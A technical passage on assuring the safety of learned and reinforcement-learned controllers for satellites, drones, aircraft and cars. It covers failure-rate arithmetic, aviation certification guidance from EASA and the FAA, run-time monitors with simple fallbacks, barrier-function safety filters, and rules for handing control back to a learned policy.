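
The hand-tuned law faces the same arithmetic, so neither learning nor randomness is responsible for the 3 billion hours.

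Sampling actions at random adds a separate source of failure. Butler and Finelli explain that conventional software does not wear out, so it is either correct or incorrect for a given input and internal state. Its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. A policy that samples its actions can also fail in a situation it previously handled correctly.

Suppose one very unlucky action could destroy a drone. At 50 actions a second, the drone makes 180,000 draws an hour. To keep the failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the probability that any one draw is dangerous must be at most

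10⁻⁹/180,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵

On a bell curve, this puts the nearest dangerous action about 7.7 standard deviations from the mean. The distance changes very little with how often the controller acts, and for a one-second loop it would be 7.2. But this calculation assigns the whole allowance to single draws and ignores runs of moderately bad draws, which caused the violations in the drifting-satellite example.

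The calculation also assumes that the random numbers follow a bell curve out to probabilities too small to check by sampling, but real generators do not. One common method, starting from 32-bit random numbers, can never produce a draw more than 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. That limit would make the drone safer than the calculation suggests, but a programming error in the generator could make it much more dangerous. Designers can avoid relying on the tail of the distribution by cutting it off at a known limit.

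### What a fleet's record covers

Road vehicles can provide useful statistics because engineers can compare them with human drivers instead of with a target of 10⁻⁹. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on a city's streets, and a fleet of driverless taxis has 20 such crashes in 100 million miles there. Allowing for chance, the fleet's true rate is probably between 12 and 31 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 100 for the human drivers. This would be strong evidence that the taxis cause fewer injuries on those streets, whether their software is learned or handwritten, and whether or not it acts randomly.

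The same record would be much weaker evidence about motorways if only 1% of the miles were driven there. Human drivers with the same crash rate would have one injury crash on average in those million motorway miles. A fleet no safer than they are would have a 37% chance of having none.

Crash rates also miss failures that affect many cars at once without injuring anyone, such as the backlog that stranded some of Waymo's taxis during the San Francisco power cut. Engineers cannot treat the taxis' 7,000 crossings of dark junctions that day as independent tests, because they all depended on the same confirmation service.

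Another difficulty is that the software changes while test miles accumulate. When engineers adjust one mode, they can show that the code for the others is unchanged, although interactions between modes may still change. Retraining a network can alter all of its weights, and so its behaviour in situations unrelated to the update. The earlier test record is still informative if the new network behaves similarly, but engineers need further tests to establish that.

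### Tracing behaviour to requirements

Because testing cannot demonstrate the required failure rates, aviation authorities also look closely at how engineers developed the software. The main standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must trace the software's behaviour to documented requirements, test each requirement, and examine what happens when equipment fails, sensor data degrade or the program receives invalid inputs.

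One requirement for the CYGNSS storm satellites is that they stop spinning before they point at the Earth. A reviewer can find the rule in the mode manager that returns them to Rate Damp first, and a tester can command the mode change and check that the rule applies. If the reviewer finds a rule that doesn't correspond to any requirement, the engineers have to explain it or remove it.

Nobody can do this with the 11,000 weights in InnoCube's network. The operators' limit on the turning rate, for example, became a penalty in the reward. For each axis, the penalty per step is

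5·(rate − 10)²

whenever the rate is above 10 degrees per second. Turning at 12 degrees per second therefore costs 20 points a second, almost as much as the 21 points for a perfect second on target. This connects the requirement to the training process, but training weighs the penalty against other rewards. A policy might accept a brief excess if it led to more time on target, and no reviewer could identify the weights that prevent this.

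Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have executed, also loses its usefulness with a neural network. If no test slows a satellite's spin enough to leave Rate Damp, the instructions for leaving that mode never run, and the coverage report shows a gap. But every input to a network passes through all of its layers, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can give 100% coverage.

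Counting combinations of active units would instead give a very large number. InnoCube's network has 192 hidden units, whose outputs vary smoothly, with no clear on and off states. If they were ReLUs, each could be on or off, allowing up to 2¹⁹² combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

A single test also covers all the code in InnoCube's hand-tuned law, because the law is one formula without branches. Coverage is no more informative for this law than for a network, but engineers can understand the formula and prove its properties directly. When a network replaces both the control laws and the logic that chooses among them, engineers have neither a branching code structure to test nor a short formula to analyze.

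Random behavior can still be traced to a requirement. The patrol drone that chooses between two gates at random might have a requirement to watch each with a probability of one half. A programmer can meet it with one line of code, a reviewer can read that line, and a tester can count the choices over a thousand simulated nights. Making a network deterministic, however, does not explain any of its weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise describe machine-learning outputs as neither random nor unpredictable, and attribute the difficulty to logic that comes from learned correlations instead of written requirements. This diagnosis is more accurate than EUROCAE's description of AI systems as non-deterministic.

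As a substitute, EASA proposes learning assurance, a set of planned checks meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers keep records from the raw data through each training run to the finished model, so an auditor can trace how a particular version was made. They also test the model on separate data and look for limits on how much worse it could perform on new inputs.

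These checks suit supervised learning, in which people supply examples with correct answers. Collins Aerospace trained a small network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing. An auditor can compare such a network's recommendations with the algorithm's. InnoCube's policy had no list of correct torques to learn from, and it generated its training data by acting in a simulator. An auditor tracing the policy would need to examine the simulator, the range of conditions it produced and the reward.

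*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS, an existing procedure for building safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning. Its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. The result is a structured argument with supporting evidence, which is useful to a reviewer but is not a proof of safety.

Another partial substitute is to declare the conditions in which a system may operate. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, calls this declared range a "proxy" for traceability. For the satellite, the range might include an inertia within 15% of nominal and starting rates of up to 5 degrees per second. An investigator could then check whether a bad torque occurred inside or outside the range. But the policy can still make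 a mistake inside it, and the investigator would then have no specific rule to inspect, as they would with a traceable system.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation software has an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could cause. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for those whose failure would have minor effects. A program that steers an aircraft directly is likely to need one of the highest levels.

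Europe has started with general guidance and will turn it into rules. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 is neither binding nor definitive, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. It covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only offline supervised learning, and only in systems without machine-learning parts at levels A or B. A frozen policy like InnoCube's meets the condition that learning must end before service, but reinforcement learning is outside the accepted methods. Switching off its random actions would not change that. (InnoCube itself did not need EASA's approval, because the agency regulates aircraft and not satellites.)

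EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to a paper it prepared for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

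EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and accepted comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It is only proposed guidance, so adding reinforcement learning does not mean that EASA will now approve a learned flight controller.

According to mefby, the draft states that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and it is meant to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. It would also allow the assurance level to be lowered by one for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system might do, so this change could matter for a policy that saves aircraft by handling faults for which no mode exists.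 The developer would still have to demonstrate the benefit, which would be difficult because unanticipated faults are rare.

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint technical standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It divides development into two linked parts. The first produces and checks the trained model, and the second installs it on the aircraft's hardware and checks that it still performs as before. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They expected that release in mid-2026, but in October EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A separate report on how the standard would need to change for reinforcement learning is due by 30 June 2027.

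The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the applicant and the FAA agree on suitable evidence for each system and record it in an "issue paper". The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting, and its first approvals will be for learned ones. It also wants to start with functions that can do little harm.

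The Collins altitude network was such a case, a level D function that only advises the pilot. Collins had to describe the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA accepted this approach in an approved issue paper and made no concessions for the network being a small part of a larger system. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins, but the example still shows that certified avionics can in principle include neural networks.

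The FAA is less satisfied with the draft joint standard, which it thinks concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
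- the expected size of its errors in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Several of these suit a learned policy. Engineers can measure how much InnoCube's torques change with small changes in its inputs, and a verifier might prove a limit on that change for a small network. The first item is harder because nobody has specified the expected torque for each situation. Engineers could compare the policy with a conventional controller, but a policy that always matched the controller would offer no extra adaptability. They could instead require results such as reaching the target within 1 degree and staying below 20 degrees per second. Those requirements apply to whole manoeuvres, so the evidence has to cover the plant as well as the network.

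European and American authorities agree on frozen models and a gradual start, but neither has an established route for approving a reinforcement-learned policy that flies an aircraft without a person checking its decisions. EASA's draft guidance does consider operation without human monitoring. According to mefby, one option is for an independent system to take over the monitoring.

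## Monitors that hand control back to a simpler controller

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned policy is safe can still guarantee some properties of the overall system by adding a run-time monitor that can overrule the policy and a fallback controller simple enough to analyse. These guarantees hold regardless of what the policy has learned, but they require the fallback to work in whatever situation caused the monitor to intervene.

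### The latest safe moment to switch

In the Simplex design, the policy controls the plant until a monitor switches to the fallback. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still keep the plant safe, which usually means before the plant breaks a limit.

Suppose a learned policy is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. The fallback simply brakes at b = 5 m/s², so it needs

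v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 m

to stop. The monitor checks the car every T = 0.1 s, and between checks the policy could accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s². The monitor can leave the policy in charge only if the remaining distance d satisfies

d ≥ v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check if the policy makes the worst possible choice. The last term is the braking distance from the speed it would then have. The total is 42.8 m. If the car starts 100 m from the obstacle and keeps a constant speed, it passes the check at 2.8 seconds, with 44 m left, and fails it at 2.9 seconds, with 42 m left. The fallback then stops the car 2 m short of the obstacle.

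A car that passes one check will still be able to stop when the next one runs, whatever the policy does in between. The proof therefore needs no bounds on the network's output beyond the car's maximum acceleration. It works for networks too large to verify and for policies that sample actions at random.

A slow monitor leaves the policy less freedom. With one check a second, the required distance rises from 42.8 m to 69.4 m.

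Late sensor data can also trigger a switch. Su and colleagues design switches that pass control to a rule-based controller if a reading does not arrive within a set time. At 20 m/s, a car travels another 10 m during an extra half-second of waiting, but switching too readily means that it seldom benefits from its learned controller. They note that always using the safe controller may severely degrade performance. Their software searches for settings that meet every strict safety requirement and then balance goals such as efficiency and comfort.

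### Monitors on two satellites

InnoCube's run-time monitor, which Djebko and colleagues call the Safety Cage, runs in parallel with the control loop and compares the satellite's telemetry with limits that operators can change by command. For the later flights, the limit on turning rate was 20 degrees per second on each axis. Wheel speed was limited to 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 in roll. The software cuts back commands that would exceed the limits on wheel speed or torque. If the satellite still exceeds a limit, the monitor switches off the active controller and the satellite idles, with no commands sent to its actuators.

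The wheel limits restrict how much harm a faulty controller can do. Accelerating a wheel from rest to 1,500 revolutions per minute can turn the satellite at about 12 degrees per second around either of its two higher-inertia axes. In roll, where the inertia is lower, 700 revolutions per minute is enough to reach 24 degrees per second, so the monitor still needs the limit on turning rate.

They also make the fallback safer. Some time after the satellite starts to idle, its wheels power down, and the angular momentum they still hold passes to the satellite's body. If outside torques had built up a lot of momentum in the wheels, switching them off could make the satellite spin fast.

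Idling is a good fallback for InnoCube because it needs no working wheel or gyroscope. The satellite has solar panels on all its long sides, so it generates more power than it uses even while tumbling. But idling does not stop a spin, and an operator has to reset the system before the next experiment.

The monitor also reacts only after the satellite has exceeded a limit. In roll, the permitted torque can increase the turn rate by 3.5 degrees per second in one second. If the monitor checks once a second, like the control loop, a satellite turning at 19.9 degrees per second could reach 23.4 before the monitor intervenes. The limit therefore has to be somewhat below the rate that would cause damage.

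Because the Safety Cage never had to intervene, the flights did not test a takeover in orbit.

A US Air Force satellite carried two other kinds of monitor. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced in July that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit, without human intervention. A watchdog checked whether the network was approaching unverified situations and could switch to a backup if it was. Guardrails checked the satellite's state and the network's outputs, and could intervene near predefined safety limits.

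Both ran only in shadow mode, where they computed their responses but could not act on them. This is a sensible first test because it can reveal false alarms without putting the satellite at risk. But it cannot show whether a backup would have recovered the satellite, because the satellite kept following the network's commands.

### Changing an action as little as possible

A monitor that switches controllers discards everything the policy wanted to do. A safety filter keeps the policy in charge and corrects only its unsafe commands. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. Tammam (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, gives the condition that each command must meet:

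dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function of h that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, so a state that starts inside the set stays inside. The filter selects the command closest to the policy's own among those that meet the condition.

For the one-axis satellite and its limit of 20 degrees per second, take

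h = 20 − ω and α(h) = 0.2·h

with ω in degrees per second. Suppose the satellite is turning at 15 degrees per second, so h is 5. The turning rate may then rise by at most 1 degree per second each second, which corresponds to a torque of 0.70 mN·m. If the policy requests 2 mN·m, the filter reduces this to 0.70. If it requests 0.5 mN·m, or any braking torque, the filter changes nothing. One second later the satellite is turning at 16 degrees per second, and the highest permitted torque is 0.56 mN·m. The rate can approach 20 but never exceed it. A second function, 20 + ω, covers turns in the other direction.

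Torque changes the turning rate at once but the angle only gradually, so a filter that limits the angle has to start braking early, as the car does. Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, simulated a satellite that has to turn without pointing its telescope into a cone around a bright object such as the Sun. Their barrier function includes a term of the same form as the car's braking distance, v²/(2b), with a setting μ in place of b.

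Despite being trained with a penalty for entering the cone, the policy entered it 2.66% of the time in 10,000 simulated turns. With the filter it never did, and the average time to settle rose only from 27.8 to 28.5 seconds. The filter could not correct the policy's other mistakes, and 0.22% of the turns did not settle on the target.

When Yang and Ben-Larbi made the setting μ 25 times smaller, the filter's assumed braking distance in effect became 25 times as long, so it intervened much earlier. The telescope still stayed out of the cone, but the average settling time rose to 37.2 seconds, and more than twice as many turns failed to settle as with no filter. All these tests used the same inertia as in training and no outside disturbances, so they show that the filter works when its model is right.

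A fault can leave the filter with no command that meets the condition. If a thruster has lost half its power, for example, the spacecraft may be unable to brake as hard as the condition requires. Tammam therefore used a relaxed version of the condition, which allows violations but penalises them. The filter can then always find a command, but it no longer provides a strict guarantee.

Tammam tested this on a simulated small satellite that had to approach another spacecraft while its actuators and sensors steadily deteriorated. A learned baseline without a filter missed its intended position by more than 45 m, and in some trials by up to 1,000 m. The learned controller with the filter stayed within 5 m of its intended position. Under normal conditions it kept to its speed limit of 0.5 m/s, but it reached its position more slowly.

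The comparison is encouraging because the faults went beyond the training conditions. But the filtered controller also trained on a range of conditions that widened as it improved, while the baseline trained on a fixed range. The better result could have come from either the filter or this difference in training.

### Returning control to the policy

With InnoCube's monitor, an operator has to restart the policy. A robot that has to finish its task alone needs a rule for returning control to the policy automatically. A poor rule can cause the system to switch back and forth without making progress, or even to become unstable, as Branicky's two modes did.

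Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, solve this by tracking lost progress. They use a function V, similar to a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the goal. The monitor switches from the learned policy to the fallback controller as soon as an action fails to reduce V by enough. That action has already happened and may have increased V, and they call this increase a debt. The fallback must reduce V by more than the largest possible debt before the policy can take over again.

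Suppose one bad action can raise V by at most 5, and the fallback takes over when V is 100. If it returned control at 98, the policy could immediately raise V to 103, and the robot would be further from its goal than when the fallback started. If the fallback must first reduce V by 8, the policy resumes at 92 or less, and the next recovery starts at 97 or less. Each recovery then starts with V at least 3 lower than the last. V cannot fall below zero, so the fallback can take over at most 34 times. If every turn also ends after a limited time, the robot must reach its goal.

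In 20 simulated runs, the robot reached its goal every time with this rule and 18 times without it. That difference is too small to measure the benefit. Heydari Shahna and colleagues also ran 24 trials with a 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground. The fallback took over eight times, and each time it met the conditions for returning control to the policy. The proof assumes exact measurements and a known limit on the debt, and the team did not verify that the real robot met the proof's conditions. The policy was a lookup table, not a neural network.

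Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, need no such function, because they use the policy's own estimate of its future reward. Their program remembers the best estimate so far. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. If the current estimate beats the best one by a set amount, the policy acts and the program records the new best.
2. Otherwise the policy still acts with some probability, which shrinks over time.
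3. In all other cases the fallback acts.

If the fallback reaches the goal with at least a certain probability, so does the combined system. This holds because the estimate has an upper limit, so it can improve only a finite number of times, and the shrinking probability allows only a finite number of further exceptions. After that, the fallback keeps control permanently.

This guarantee limits how long the learned policy can act. Suppose the estimate starts at −100, cannot exceed 0, and must improve by 0.5 each time. The policy then acts at most 200 times because of improvements. If the probability of an exception starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, exceptions add at most 100 steps on average. In a loop that runs 50 times a second, the policy is therefore in control for at most six seconds on average. Designers can make the probability shrink more slowly, so that the policy handles most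 of a short task. The basic guarantee covers only reaching the goal, not what happens on the way. A second theorem limits how far the system can stray, but it needs stronger assumptions.

### When the fallback faces the unanticipated situation

People want a learned policy because it may handle situations for which no mode exists. But a monitor is particularly likely to intervene in these situations and switch to a hand-configured fallback mode, so the system may be no more adaptable than its fallback when adaptability matters most.

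The severity of this conflict depends on what the monitor checks. A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar situations will tend to switch off the policy even when the policy is working. When InnoCube's wheels started late, for example, such a monitor might have switched off a policy that went on to settle the satellite. The Safety Cage checked physical limits instead and left the policy in control.

A monitor that checks physical limits has a different weakness, because the limits are usually calculated for a system that is working normally. In the car example, the limit is based on brakes that slow the car at 5 m/s². If a wet road halves that deceleration, the car needs 80 m to stop. The monitor still intervenes only when 42 m are left, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 14 m/s (50 km/h).

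The designers could assume weak brakes from the start, but the monitor would then require about 84 m at this speed on dry roads too, and it would take control away from the learned driver much more often. Covering more faults in the guarantee therefore leaves the learned driver less freedom in ordinary driving.

A filter can prevent a policy from correcting a fault. Suppose the satellite is turning at 15 degrees per second and its reaction wheel is connected in reverse. A policy with memory has detected the reversal and requests +2 mN·m, which slows this satellite. The filter is designed for normal wiring, so it treats the command as a dangerous acceleration and cuts it to 0.70 mN·m. The satellite slows by 1 degree per second instead of 2.9.

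Above 20 degrees per second, the filter makes the satellite spin faster. At 22, for example, it requires a command of −0.28 mN·m or lower, which would slow a healthy satellite but accelerates this one. The required command gets stronger as the spin rate rises. Without the filter, the policy would have stopped the spin.

The best protection against this is a fallback that relies on as little as possible. Idling works for the InnoCube satellite whichever way its wheels are connected, unless it is already spinning dangerously fast. But a drone cannot idle in the air, and a car that stops may block an ambulance. Designers can also write different fallbacks for different faults, but the monitor then has to identify the fault before choosing one, which is the same diagnosis problem that mode logic has.

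### Training the policy with its protection

A fallback can also cause trouble by leaving the plant in states that the policy cannot handle. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, studied a simulated car whose PPO policy often got stuck, leaving the car stationary for 26% to 67% of each episode. They added a hand-written recovery module that takes over after a collision, when the car leaves the road, or when it has hardly moved for 50 steps. If the car is almost stationary, the module works through six fixed commands, three of them in reverse. It returns control when the car exceeds 5 km/h or after 30 steps.

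Adding this module to the finished policy lowered the reward in all three test scenarios: a straight road, a roundabout and a T-junction. Fatima and colleagues conclude that the policy could not work with interventions it had not been trained for. For example, it had no experience of driving in reverse.

The team then trained the same policy further with the module active. When the module drove forwards, the car's command was 80% the module's and 20% the policy's. The policy also earned a small bonus for actions with a low risk of collision, as estimated from driving records. The retrained policy earned significantly more reward than the original did with the same module, and drove further and faster. In 9 of 20 episodes at the roundabout, the module never had to act.

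Training with the module probably helped, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the retrained policy also had more practice and a new reward that favoured speed. None of the four versions in the study had trained with the module but without the risk estimates, so the contribution of the estimates is also unclear. Although reward rose, Fatima and colleagues name a higher collision rate as a drawback of driving with the recovery module.

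For designers, this means that the plant the policy acts on includes the monitor and the fallback controller. A policy trained without them may struggle when it has to resume control mid-manoeuvre after an intervention.

A policy trained together with a filter may come to rely on it. If the filter always brakes in time, driving at full speed towards every limit doesn't reduce the policy's reward. Tammam's training countered this by reducing the reward whenever the filter had to change a command, which gave the policy an incentive to choose safe commands itself.

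### Proven control inside the model, learning outside it

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, reverse the usual arrangement. Their method limits a learning controller to actions proven safe while the plant behaves as the model predicts, and removes the limits if the plant deviates from the model.

In the example, a car following another car has three possible actions. It may always drop back. It may keep its relative speed only if both cars are moving equally fast. It may close in only if, after doing so until the next decision, it could still avoid a collision by dropping back. This last condition is a stopping-distance rule like the one in the Simplex example. The proof allows any sequence of permitted actions, so the learner can look for the most useful one.

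At every step, a model monitor compares the car's last movement with the equations behind the proof. If they agree, a controller monitor limits the learner to actions the proof allows; otherwise, the learner may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that the car never collides, even during learning, as long as the equations are accurate.

The model monitor would detect after one second that the satellite with the reversed wheel was turning the wrong way. The method would then lift the restrictions, and a policy that had learned to recognise a reversed wheel could stop the spin without interference from a filter.

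Fulton and Platzer compared their method with ordinary learning in simulation. After 100,000 training steps, they tested both controllers from 12,848 starting conditions. The second pair of columns shows results from tests in which the simulator had a 5% probability of moving the cars slightly closer together, a change the model did not predict.

| Outcome | Restricted, accurate model | Ordinary, accurate model | Restricted, with jumps | Ordinary, with jumps |
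|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 | 5 | 10,561 |
| Lost the car ahead | 12,375 | 2,284 | 12,359 | 2,242 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 | 484 | 45 |

The restrictions prevented almost every crash, but the restricted car lost the car ahead in 96% of the starting conditions. More training or a better learning algorithm might improve this, since the team used a very simple one.

The jumps are also a mild test of what happens outside the model, because after each one the car again moved as the equations predict and the restrictions soon returned. A reversed wheel, by contrast, stays reversed, so the satellite would remain without a guarantee until someone corrected the model. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes. When jumps occurred half of the time, this reduced the number of starting conditions that led to a crash from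 41 to 34.

### Choosing between the two arrangements

A fallback is easier to defend if the plant has a safe resting state that needs little working equipment, and if waiting there does little harm. InnoCube meets both conditions. Its operators can leave it tumbling for days while they study the telemetry, so there is no reason to test a policy's actions on it with a broken wheel.

Removing the restrictions on a learned policy is easier to defend if the system has no safe state in which to idle, or if the fallback's assumptions have clearly failed. For example, an aircraft with a jammed rudder cannot idle, and a control law whose proof requires a working rudder is no longer guaranteed to work. Switching to a policy trained on damaged aircraft therefore sacrifices no guarantee, though tests are needed to determine whether the policy flies the aircraft better. The policy should also have learned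 to handle damage in simulation, because there is no time for trial and error near the ground.

False alarms matter more in Fulton and Platzer's arrangement than in the Simplex design, where a false alarm puts a healthy plant under a proven controller and the system loses some performance. A false alarm from a model monitor lifts the restrictions on a policy while the plant is healthy, which discards a guarantee that still held. A monitor that required exact agreement with the equations would raise false alarms constantly, because every sensor has noise. The designers have to allow some disagreement, but if they allow too much, the monitor will miss real faults.

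Designers can also use the two arrangements in sequence. A policy controls the plant under a monitor, and the fallback takes over near a limit. If the plant then fails to respond as the fallback's proof assumes, a second policy takes control, much like Willoughby's last-resort controller. In the car on the wet road, the second check would detect within a few tenths of a second that the brakes were delivering only half the expected force. The car would have less than 42 m left and need 80 m to stop, so it could avoid the obstacle only by steering around it, which a fallback that can only brake cannot do.
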